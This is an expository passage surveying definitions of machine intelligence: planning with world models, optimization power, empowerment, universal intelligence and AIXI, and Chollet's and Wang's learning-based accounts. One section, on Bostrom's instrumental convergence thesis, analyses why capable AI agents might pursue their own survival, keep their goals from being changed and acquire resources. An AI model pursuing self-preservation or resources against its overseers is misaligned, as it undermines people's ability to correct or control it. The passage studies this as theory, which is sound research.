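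One test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The higher levels retained the robot's location but not the position of its legs, which swing too fast to predict far ahead. The robot reached its goal 18% of the time with one level and 73% of the time with three, which also used less computing power for planning. A comparable stack whose levels all shared one kind of summary did little more than half as well, so part of the gain came from leaving out detail. Adding a fourth level didn't improve results in the maze, and even three levels did badly on a block-pushing task, probably because the training recordings were too short.

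*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that planning on two timescales has also helped real robots with tasks in which they must first move away from the goal. An agent that always takes the step that looks best right now can't do these tasks. However, *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites evidence that planning can fail even with a strong world model, because a limited search misses the good plans. This supports the earlier point that a good forecaster doesn't become a good planner just by adding a final step to pick the best option.

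### LeCun's case in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta to start AMI, a company that builds world models. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he told an audience in Paris in July that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence. He granted in Seoul in October that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, according to the Chinese news report *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (金融界, 2026). But robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. He blames a lack of reliable knowledge of physical causes, and wants systems that predict how particular actions will change their surroundings.

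The earlier answer to Sutton, that people write down what happens, also applies to LeCun. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, adds that predicting text can teach a model which actions people choose as well as what those actions lead to. For example, to continue "to stop the leak, he", the model has to predict an action. Proving a hard theorem presumably takes some planning too. The contrast between theorems and housework is good evidence that AI knows less about the physical world, but weak evidence that language models lack foresight.

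LeCun is the best-known advocate of building machines around foresight, but a paper he co-wrote treats foresight as a means to intelligence, and its definition of the goal doesn't mention planning. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI should aim to learn to exceed humans at anything important, and that the natural measure is how quickly it adapts to new tasks. It describes world models as a useful mechanism for planning and for handling a task without practice.

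### Optimization power

Yudkowsky proposed a measure of steering in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. List all the possible outcomes, and count how many the agent would like at least as much as the one it got. Then

optimization power = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

For example, suppose that 1,024 flats are for rent and you get your favourite. Only one outcome is that good, so you have exerted log₂(1,024 ÷ 1) = 10 bits. Getting your fourth choice would be 8 bits, because four outcomes are at least that good. Each extra bit means that half as many outcomes are at least as good as the one you got.

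The formula requires knowing what the agent wants, because any string of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if an agent wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky proposes using some of the evidence to infer the agent's preferences, then checking whether they predict the rest. The formula also needs a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which compares several later proposals, uses what would probably happen if the agent did nothing. If you had a 50% chance of being offered your favourite flat without doing anything, getting it scores only 1 bit.

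A more serious problem for the foresight view is that the measure ignores how the agent got its result. Someone who picks outcomes at random and keeps the best will need about a thousand tries to reach 10 bits and about a million to reach 20. Natural selection produced eyes through a long process of trial and selection, without foresight. One commenter complained that the formula leaves out the number of trials. Yudkowsky had reserved that for his definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization". Craik's small-scale model is one way to be efficient, because trials in the head take little time or effort.

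Another commenter imagined preferences as heights on a landscape. A walker on a single hill can reach the top by always going up. In a landscape with many hills, a walker may have to go down into a valley before reaching the highest peak. If both peaks are equally rare, both walkers get the same score, although only the second had to accept an early loss for a later gain.

A third commenter asked how intelligence differs from wealth, which also helps people reach unlikely outcomes. Someone replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when you buy a phone that clever engineers designed. This explains where the intelligence came from, but it also means that the buyer can reach such outcomes without being intelligent.

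### Keeping options open

Other measures avoid the problem of preferences by leaving them out. *Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how many different futures an agent can bring about. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, define it as the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's next few actions, A, and the state that results, S:

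E = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

H(S) is the uncertainty about where the agent will end up, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know its actions. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If every action has a definite result, H(S | A) is zero and E is log₂ of the number of states the agent can reach.

For example, an agent in a corridor of nine cells can move left, move right or stay put at each step. In two steps from the middle it can reach five cells, so E is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. From the end it can reach only three, so E is 1.58 bits. If the floor were so slippery that the agent's moves had no effect on where it slid, E would be zero, even though the agent might end up anywhere.

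The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed something similar in 2013. Their *causal entropic force* is

F = T ∇S

Here S is the entropy of all the paths a system might take over a set period, and T sets the strength of the force. The system moves in whichever direction makes its possible futures more varied. In simulations, a particle drifted to the middle of its box, a cart swung a pole upright and balanced it, and a disc used a second disc to get a third out of a narrow tube. Unlike empowerment, this entropy includes variety due to chance, so the slippery floor would not score zero. The force does not act on ordinary carts. Somebody has to compute it by simulating futures, so the calculation involves a great deal of foresight but no goal in the ordinary sense.

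In the corridor, keeping options open helps when the agent doesn't know where it will need to be. Suppose food will appear in one of the nine cells in two steps' time, and the agent has no idea which. It can reach the food 5 times out of 9 from the middle but only 3 times out of 9 from the end, so the position with higher empowerment also gives a better chance of eating. Now suppose the agent learns that the food will be in the far-left cell and that it must stay there to eat. If it maximizes only empowerment, it will stay in the middle and miss the food.

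Keeping options open is a strategy for when you don't yet know what you will need. A chess player who only wanted to keep moves available would never give checkmate, because it ends the game. Giving up an option can even be an advantage. Bostrom notes that an agent might bind itself to keep its word so that others will make deals with it. He also mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life and digests part of its brain.

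Hayashi and Takahashi argue for a closer link, in which an ideal learning agent comes to maximise empowerment just by getting better at earning reward. They rewrite empowerment as the sum of the mutual information and a term for how closely the agent's policy matches the best one. As the agent learns, the match becomes perfect, but a better match doesn't by itself increase the mutual information. If the best policy leads to a dead end with a huge reward, a perfect learner will go there and lose its options.

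### How far goals reach

The biologist Michael Levin compares minds by the size of their goals. A system's *cognitive light cone* is the boundary, in space and time, of the largest goal it can work towards. The name comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains all the events that it could affect or be affected by. A bacterium pursues sugar in its immediate surroundings over a few minutes. A dog has a much larger range, but it won't work towards something happening next month in another town. People work for causes that will outlast them. Levin also applies the idea to groups of cells, such as those that rebuild a salamander's lost leg and stop when it is complete.

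This measure comes closest to the everyday idea of a far-sighted person. But an agent with a short reach, such as one that takes the quick payoff on path A, may be unable to see further ahead, or it may just not care about later payoffs.

Bostrom uses an extreme case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future normally, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning. One could test this by paying him today to organise somebody else's Tuesday. If he does it well, he neglects his own Tuesdays because of what he cares about rather than because he can't plan for them.

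How far into the future an agent's goals reach therefore depends on both its ability and its concern. An excellent planner who stops caring about the distant future has a smaller light cone but is just as intelligent by Bostrom's definition. Levin's measure would be better evidence of intelligence if the agents being compared cared equally about the future, but people, dogs and bacteria presumably don't.

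### A chess engine

Stockfish, a chess program, searches through a huge number of possible continuations and picks a move by comparing where they lead, which is foresight by any definition. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that Stockfish steers chessboards better than any human. Goldfeder and colleagues add that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest player, is not objectively good at chess, because it isn't very hard to write a program that plays much better. If intelligence were only foresight used to reach a goal, Stockfish would be among the most intelligent things on earth.

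Most people would say that Stockfish is very good at chess but not intelligent in any wider sense. Both definitions can fit this view, because Bostrom's includes the words "in general" and Yudkowsky's the word "cross-domain". But Stockfish has plenty of foresight, so under these definitions it falls short of general intelligence for lack of breadth. A defender can reply that general intelligence is *broad* foresight, and that Stockfish models only one small world. That position is coherent, but it makes foresight at most half of the definition, and someone could still ask whether breadth alone would be enough.

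### Convergent intermediate goals

Bostrom's definition has been most influential through his argument about what intelligent machines would do. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he lists are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. For example, more computers would be useful both to a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and to one whose goal is to cure a disease.

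This argument assumes that intelligence is skill at planning. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to pursue these goals more reliably because they are more likely to recognise what would help them. A pure forecaster has nothing to gain from surviving, however accurate it is. An agent that acts from habit would gather resources only if doing so, or something like it, had helped before, whereas a planner can see how resources it has never had would be useful.

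The thesis also depends on how much an agent values later rewards. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of γ earns 1 unit of whatever it wants at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total. If it instead spends the first step acquiring a tool and then earns 2 units at every later step, the total is 2γ/(1 − γ). The tool is the better choice whenever γ is above 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 without the tool and 18 with it, whether the units are paperclips or cures. With γ = 0.4, they are about 1.67 and 1.33, so an equally intelligent agent would not acquire the tool. Bostrom likewise notes that a strong preference for early rewards discourages investment, and that powerful rivals or high costs can make acquiring more resources a bad plan.

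### Three senses of "intelligence"

Bostrom developed these ideas in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum post, objects that the book uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks humans can do; a single quantity, a bit like IQ, that can go up or down; and, in the chapter on what machines would want, skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, as in the 2012 paper.

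According to the post, the book's conclusion depends on all three definitions of intelligence. For a machine to improve itself faster and faster, intelligence must be a single quantity that feeds its own growth. For it to hack, do research and manipulate people, intelligence must include the full range of human abilities. But a machine that wants only paperclips is plausible only if intelligence is planning skill. A machine with every human ability could also reflect on moral dilemmas and its own desires, and would be unlikely to keep believing that only paperclips mattered.

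A commenter responds to two of these points. Self-improvement doesn't need a single quantity, because a machine could improve several abilities at once. Some famous intellectuals knew literature deeply and had a talent for moral philosophy but held appalling values, so a broad mind doesn't guarantee good goals. If this is right, Bostrom could use the broad sense of intelligence throughout and still keep the orthogonality thesis, although human examples can't show that a broad mind could want only paperclips.

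The reply doesn't explain how planning skill would enable a machine to manipulate people. Someone can plan very well and still persuade nobody because they have no idea how others will react. Bostrom's definition includes prediction, so an agent that was good at prediction "in general" would also have to be good at predicting people. But on that reading, planning skill already covers most of what humans can do, and the definition depends as much on the range of situations an agent can handle as on how far ahead it looks.

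## Intelligence as success across many environments

Stockfish can only play chess, so breadth seems to matter at least as much as foresight. Legg and Hutter base their definition on breadth, writing that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". They turned this definition into a formula called *universal intelligence*, which critics and test designers have worked with ever since.

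### The formula

For an agent with policy π, universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. An environment may involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the odds. Legg and Hutter exclude environments that no program could simulate, because nobody could test an agent in one and most of them would have no pattern to learn. They argue that this excludes nothing in known physics.

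V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The environment sets the goal by determining what earns a reward, so a chess environment might reward checkmate. No environment may give a total reward of more than 1, which keeps the sum finite.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of a program that simulates the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight, as in Solomonoff's predictor. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that use Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. On an IQ test, 58 would be a wrong answer, and an agent that made such guesses would usually do badly on Legg and Hutter's measure too.

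Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence. It gets a high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight because the rules of chess take many bits to write down, and it gets almost no reward elsewhere. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation and tries a random action one time in ten. This program scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment, even though it looks only as far as the next reward and Deep Blue searches many moves ahead. Under this measure, success across many environments can therefore outweigh any amount of foresight in a single game.

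### What happens inside the agent doesn't count

This formula scores an agent only on its policy, so two agents with the same policy get the same score, even if one simulates the future in detail and the other looks up each action in a list that somebody else wrote. A definition of this form therefore can't make foresight part of the meaning of "intelligence".

To attack behavioural tests of intelligence, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to whatever the other person says. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine could get a high score, and they don't mind, because they care only about how well it works. They also leave efficiency out of the definition. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

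This departs from ordinary use, since most people would hesitate to call a list intelligent. The difference matters little in practice, because with ten possible observations at each step, a list covering every history of 100 steps would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any agent that could actually exist has to work out most of its actions, by looking ahead or in some other way.

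### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, and its design consists almost entirely of prediction and planning. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes how it chooses each action:

1. Take every program that could be simulating the environment, discard those that would have responded differently to the agent's past actions, and weight the rest by length as Solomonoff's predictor does.
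2. Consider every possible sequence of actions and responses up to a final step, m. Working backwards from the end, average over the environment's responses using the weights, and take the best action wherever the agent has a choice.
3. Perform the first action, observe the response and start again.

In symbols, the next action is

arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (r_t + … + r_m) × ξ

Each "max" is a choice by the agent, and each Σ is an average over what the environment might do next. The terms r_t to r_m are the rewards from now until step m, and ξ is the total weight of the programs that would respond in the way being considered.

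Suppose two programs still fit the history and two steps remain. A 3-bit program gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses the left button, and a 5-bit program gives a reward of 1 whenever it presses the right button. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Pressing left first has an expected total reward of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, because AIXI will switch buttons if the first press brings no reward. Pressing right first has an expected total reward of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. AIXI therefore presses left, and its calculation already includes the value of what it will learn from the first press.

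AIXI has foresight, but foresight raises its score only by earning reward. A list of the actions AIXI would take in every situation would score just as highly.

Nobody can build AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can find its choices, even by revising its answers until they settle. A program that revises its answers this way can find the choices of an agent whose expected reward is as close as you like to AIXI's. Hutter also describes a version that considers only programs of up to l bits and gives each one t units of time per step. It needs roughly t × 2^l units of time for every action, which is about 10³⁰ × t for programs of up to 100 bits.

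### How much patience the measure rewards

Legg and Hutter use a playground slide to show how looking ahead can raise a score. At step k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^−(k+4) or climb for no reward. Once at the top, it slides down on the next step whatever it does, and a slide at step k earns 2^−k. An agent that always maximizes its next reward will rest forever and collect 1/16 in total. One that looks two steps ahead will keep climbing and sliding and collect 1/3. An agent acting from habit would do equally well once it had learned to value climbing.

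How much an agent gains from patience depends on how the measure counts later rewards. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps, the first agent leads by 90 to 36. Their totals are equal at 640 steps, and after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900.

A discount factor would set the relative value of early and late reward, but it would also fix a planning horizon, and for every horizon some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter also considered dividing the reward at step i by i², which makes the agent's horizon grow in proportion to its age. They found this appealing because people of age k rarely seem to plan more than about k years ahead. In the end they used no discount and instead capped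 each environment's total reward at 1. Some environments give reward early and others late, so the relative value of early and late reward depends on how the measure weights those environments.

An environment might give a reward of 1 for a correct first action, but only after n steps. Its program has to specify n, so longer delays generally need more bits and get less weight. A delay of exactly 1,000,000 steps loses little weight because it is easy to specify, while an irregular delay such as 837,412 steps loses more. The weight still falls far more slowly than with a fixed discount factor, so the measure rewards patience even over very long delays, though unevenly.

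An agent with unlimited patience can end up with no reward. Hutter imagines an agent that earns *l* days of holiday after √*l* consecutive days of work, and gets a reward only on holiday. If it will live for 110 days, it should work for 10 and then take the other 100 off. If it expects to live forever, it can always earn a longer holiday by working one more day, so it never stops working and its total reward is zero. Hutter wasn't sure whether the choice of how far ahead an agent should plan was a minor detail or a central problem for any system that plans.

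### Changing the reference computer

The weights also depend on the reference computer, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A does well in the first and agent B in the second.

| Agent | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Score with complexities 2 and 5 | Score with complexities 5 and 2 |
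|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.266 |

A's first score is 0.9/4 + 0.1/32 = 0.228, which beats B's 0.156. If a different reference computer swaps the two complexities, B wins 0.266 to 0.053, although neither agent has changed.

The effect of such a change on Solomonoff's predictor can become negligible as data accumulates, because the change adds at most a fixed number of bits to the length of any program and so to the predictor's total log loss. In universal intelligence, those extra bits change the weights of environments in the final score. A difference of three bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by eight, and no later evidence corrects it.

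Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a badly chosen reference computer can make AIXI stick to a foolish policy, such as always pressing the left button. Their argument applies to any policy that a program could follow. It uses an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of programs until the agent departs from the policy, and then gives no reward forever, an outcome they call hell. The reference computer can be chosen so that AIXI is 91% sure it is in this environment. Pressing the right button is then worth at most 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so AIXI will keep pressing left as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.1 for doing so.

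AIXI will never discover its mistake. While it keeps pressing left, the environments with and without hell produce the same observations, so its confidence stays at 91%. Only pressing the other button could provide evidence, and AIXI expects that to be a disaster. It has unlimited computing power and plans perfectly, but it behaves stupidly because its model of the untried action is wrong.

With some reference computers, ordinary AIXI therefore scores close to the minimum and the simpleton close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective". Hutter had earlier reported that AIXI was *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, including always pressing left, is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, so this property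 does not distinguish AIXI from other policies.

### Replies to the result

An obvious reply is that nobody would choose such a computer. Legg and Hutter had acknowledged that the ranking of agents could change with the reference computer, and suggested allowing only simple computers. They expected switching between them to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. But "simple" needs a definition that doesn't depend on a choice of computer, and they admitted that nobody had found an elegant one.

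Other replies would change how the agent learns. Leike and Hutter mention adding extra exploration, or making the agent optimistic about what it hasn't tried. A commenter in the forum discussion *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* proposes a training phase in which an operator overrides the controls to make the agent try various actions, so that it learns there is no hell. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, also expected AIXI to score highly on any reference computer if it could practise before the test.

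Exploration doesn't fully solve the problem, because some mistakes are permanent. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action determines whether the agent gets full reward forever or none, and the right action in one is wrong in the other. No agent can be sure of doing well in both. These changes also improve AIXI without fixing the measure. In the earlier example, the ranking of agents A and B reverses when the weights change, even if neither has false beliefs.

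### Turning the formula into a test

The practical question is whether the ranking holds up on a reference computer that someone might reasonably choose. Legg and Veness wrote their environments in BF, a programming language with eight instructions, and added a ninth that produces random symbols. Their test generates each program by picking instructions at random until it reaches an end marker. Short programs therefore come up more often, so the test doesn't need separate weights. It discards programs that take too long to run. Rewards range from −100 to 100, and a random bit determines whether they are reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores 0 on average. An agent's *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient*, or AIQ, is its average score over the sampled environments, which numbered 10,000 for most agents.

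With 100,000 steps per environment, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected. An agent that tracked only the average reward for each action beat the random one. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard model-free method, did better than both. MC-AIXI, a scaled-down AIXI that learns a world model and plans with it, scored highest. Results were broadly similar when the environments used 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since BF was the only language they tried.

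Looking ahead clearly helped MC-AIXI, whose score rose consistently as Legg and Veness let it simulate more possible futures before each action. Letting it learn larger world models seemed to stop helping after a point. MC-AIXI led in longer runs, but model-free agents beat it in shorter ones, apparently because it took a long time to learn its world model. Whether a planning agent scores highest on this test therefore depends partly on how long the test lasts.

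José Hernández-Orallo had developed a different kind of test, the C-test, in the late 1990s. It asks people or programs to continue letter series such as a, d, g, j, and measures the complexity of each series. Legg and Hutter thought it produced reasonable results for people, but they criticised it for testing only prediction, because nothing the test-taker does affects the series. In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an *anytime test* with interactive environments. An examiner could stop it at any moment and still have an estimate, which would improve with more time. They intended it for people, animals, machines and extraterrestrials.

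In 2011 Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared people with a simple Q-learning program, which only keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each state. The test environments had 3, 6 or 9 randomly connected states, and rewards and punishments moved through them along a fixed random path. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, a file compressor. Legg and Veness report that people did no better than the program.

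If people and a table of values score the same, either the test misses most of human intelligence or people are less general than they think. Legg and Veness suspect the problem is the test's environments, since random patterns suit algorithms better than people. Knowing about objects or other people doesn't help in a handful of randomly connected states. But Legg and Hutter had anticipated something like this result. They pointed out that much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

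### Are simple environments more likely?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome relating intelligence to decisions across many environments but reject the weighting by simplicity. They find "simplicity" too vague and know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Machine learning researchers have good reasons to prefer simple models, such as less computation and better predictions on new data, but Dominitz and Manski point out that these reasons hold even if the truth is complex.

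They describe two decision rules that need no probabilities. *Maximin* chooses the option with the best worst case. *Minimax regret* compares each option with the best available one in every environment, and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Both rules favour B in the earlier example, whichever reference computer is used. B's worst result is 0.5 and A's is 0.1, while B's largest shortfall is 0.4 and A's is 0.9.

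However, neither rule can rank agents across all computable environments, because every agent ties unless the set of environments is narrowed first. Some environments give no reward whatever the agent does, so every agent has a worst case of zero. Others put a reward of 1 behind one of N doors and allow a single try. Any agent opens at least one of the doors with a probability of at most 1/N, so its largest shortfall approaches 1 as N grows.

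Dominitz and Manski think intelligence lies in this narrowing down. An intelligent decision-maker considers a realistic set of possibilities, without assuming more than they know or ignoring credible information. Their main example is missing data. Watching more patients take treatment B won't show what treatment A would have done for them, just as AIXI learns nothing about the right button by pressing the left one. Both cases require an assumption about what nobody has observed, and looking further ahead doesn't provide that assumption.

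Legg and Hutter's weights have a partial defence. Infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight if the total is to be finite. Only finitely many have programs shorter than any given length, so the total weight of the rest must shrink towards zero as that length increases. Some preference for simplicity is therefore unavoidable. But this argument doesn't require the weight to halve with every bit, and with equal weights B would have beaten A from the start.

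### Agents inside the world they predict

Legg and Hutter's formula also assumes that the agent stands outside its environment. The environment can send the agent observations and rewards but cannot change how it chooses. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game. A real machine's actions might damage the hardware it runs on, but the formula cannot represent an action that changes the agent's policy.

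One solution is for the agent to predict its own actions by the same rules it uses for everything else. Wyeth and Hutter studied an agent of this kind, called joint AIXI. For some sequences of actions, it fails to learn an environment in which the reward copies the last action. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn to predict any deterministic environment. Their proof of the failure assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

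AIXI also can't consider a world that contains another AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and AIXI itself isn't computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces environments with *universes* that include the agent, and the agent predicts both its observations and its own actions. The paper uses a *reflective oracle*, a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. This lets such agents predict one another consistently, without an endless chain of predictions about predictions.

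An embedded agent can disagree with an ordinary planner about the consequences of an action. Suppose two copies of an agent must each decide whether to cooperate. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats its copy's choice as independent will defect, because it gets more points that way whatever the copy does. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues show that this reasoning follows from a preference for simple universes, because a universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two different agents.

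Both agents look ahead and want the same thing, but they make opposite choices because they disagree about whether an agent's choice is evidence about its copy's choice. Anyone who defines intelligence as foresight would have to specify which agent correctly foresaw the consequences of its action.

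## Intelligence as efficient learning or as a range of abilities

Universal intelligence scores an agent on the rewards it earns, regardless of how it acquired its policy. Builders who know which environments carry the most weight can raise an agent's score by building in good policies for them, without making the agent better at learning. Some researchers therefore define intelligence as the ability to learn. Others define general intelligence by the range of things people can do rather than by a single principle. Both kinds of definition include foresight, but usually as a small part.

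### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a machine's skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough built-in rules or training data. Skill is much better evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that are useful for many other tasks, while a chess program may not have needed such abilities. In Chollet's view, people who call the program intelligent are mistaking the intelligence of the researchers who wrote it for the program's own.

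He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill at tasks that involve something new. With simplified symbols, his formula is

I = average over tasks of [v × Σ p(C) × G ÷ (B + E)]

The tasks come from a chosen range, such as those that matter to people, and v is the value of reaching a good standard at a task. The sum runs over every course of training C that brings the system to that standard, and p(C) is the probability of that course, so a system that often fails to reach the standard loses credit. The other three terms are fractions of the shortest program that does the task well enough:

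- B, built-in knowledge, is the fraction the system has at the start.
- E, experience, is the fraction that training supplies. If a slow learner needs the same lesson twice, the lesson counts twice.
- G, generalisation difficulty, is the fraction still missing from the system's built-in knowledge and the simplest program that does perfectly in training.

Suppose the shortest good program for a new task is 100 bits long. Two learners each start with 20 of those bits (B = 0.2), get another 40 from the training examples, and have to work out the last 40 for themselves (G = 0.4). Both end up equally skilled, but the fast learner absorbs each lesson the first time, so its E is 0.4 and its score is 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.67. The slow learner needs every lesson twice, so its E is 0.8 and its score is 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4.

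Now suppose a third system starts with the whole program installed. B is 1, G is 0, and its score is 0 however well it performs, because it had nothing to learn. If the task is chess, this system could be a finished engine that looks many moves ahead and beats everyone, but its foresight would not raise its score.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because the lengths are Kolmogorov complexities, so Chollet designed a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows about three pairs of small coloured grids, with a "before" and an "after" in each pair. The test-taker works out the rule and gets three tries to draw the "after" for a new grid. The tasks assume only knowledge that infants seem to have, such as that objects persist and can touch. Chollet kept 200 tasks private so that developers couldn't prepare for them. The grids don't react to anything,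 so the test-taker never has to consider what an action will lead to. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, requires exploring and planning.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may end up measuring a talent for those puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. The way people ordinarily use the word supports this doubt. An elderly judge who takes months to learn to use a new phone may still write brilliant rulings, and few people would call her unintelligent.

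### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Wang also puts learning at the centre, but without a formula. He defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to one's environment with "insufficient knowledge and resources", which means that the system is finite, works in real time, and is open to tasks nobody prepared it for. A taxi driver in an unfamiliar city meets all three conditions. She can't memorise every street, she has to choose a lane before the lights change, and the next passenger may want to go anywhere.

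By adaptation, Wang means using past experience to predict future situations and using limited resources to meet unlimited demands, so prediction is part of his definition of intelligence. An attempt counts as adaptation even if it fails. If the driver takes the road that has always been fastest and runs into new roadworks, she has still adapted, because she made good use of what she knew. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, as people do when they judge animals and human experts. Otherwise, a system that always adjusts sensibly but never gets anything right could count as highly intelligent.

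Wang treats fixed ability as the opposite of intelligence, and calls it instinct in animals and computation in machines. His book *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes an "instinctive" system as one that always gives the same solution to the same problem. A chess engine that keeps no memory of its games fits this description, however deeply it searches. Wang adds that people don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility. AIXI does this, so although it has the highest possible universal intelligence, it is a poor example of intelligence as Wang defines it.

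In Wang's view, intelligence has an advantage only where things change, but slowly enough for past experience to remain a guide. In a stable environment, instinct is simpler and more efficient, and in a completely unpredictable one neither works. Planning is likewise useless when the planner can't tell what its actions will lead to. But he gives planning no special status. In NARS, the reasoning system he built on his definition, planning is one aspect of a single process that also produces learning, searching and communicating.

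### The artificial scientist

Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, starts from Wang's definition and asks what is adapting. Legg and Hutter assess software, as does Chollet, but whether software succeeds also depends on the machine that runs it and on its surroundings. A program that lets one robot walk may topple another with longer legs. Bennett therefore assesses the whole system. If system A can complete every task that system B can, and more, A is more adaptable. This comparison doesn't require weighting the tasks, but it leaves many pairs unranked, such as a surgeon who can't make a violin and a violin maker who can't remove an appendix.

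Bennett reserves the term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) for a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" can "prioritise, plan and perform useful experiments". It needs motives and a grasp of cause and effect, and it must balance acquiring knowledge with using it. Bennett therefore requires planning for AGI but doesn't include it in the definition of intelligence. Someone who thinks foresight is central could ask why learners need it as soon as they have to find things out for themselves.

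### Whether learning takes foresight

Chollet and Wang agree that a planner can be highly skilled without learning anything, and conclude that its skill isn't intelligence. One could reply that learning well requires foresight, because a learner has to choose what to remember and what to try.

Chollet's own paper offers some support for this reply. He points out that generalising requires keeping information that looks useless now but may be useful later. In his example, a program learning to label points on a line has seen that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A program that had stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right. Bennett reports a similar result from experiments with binary arithmetic, where choosing the least restrictive rule that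 met the requirements generalised 110% to 500% better than choosing the simplest one. Chollet also imagines a ten-year-old who has learned only whatever brought in the most candy so far, and who would therefore be badly prepared for the next ten years.

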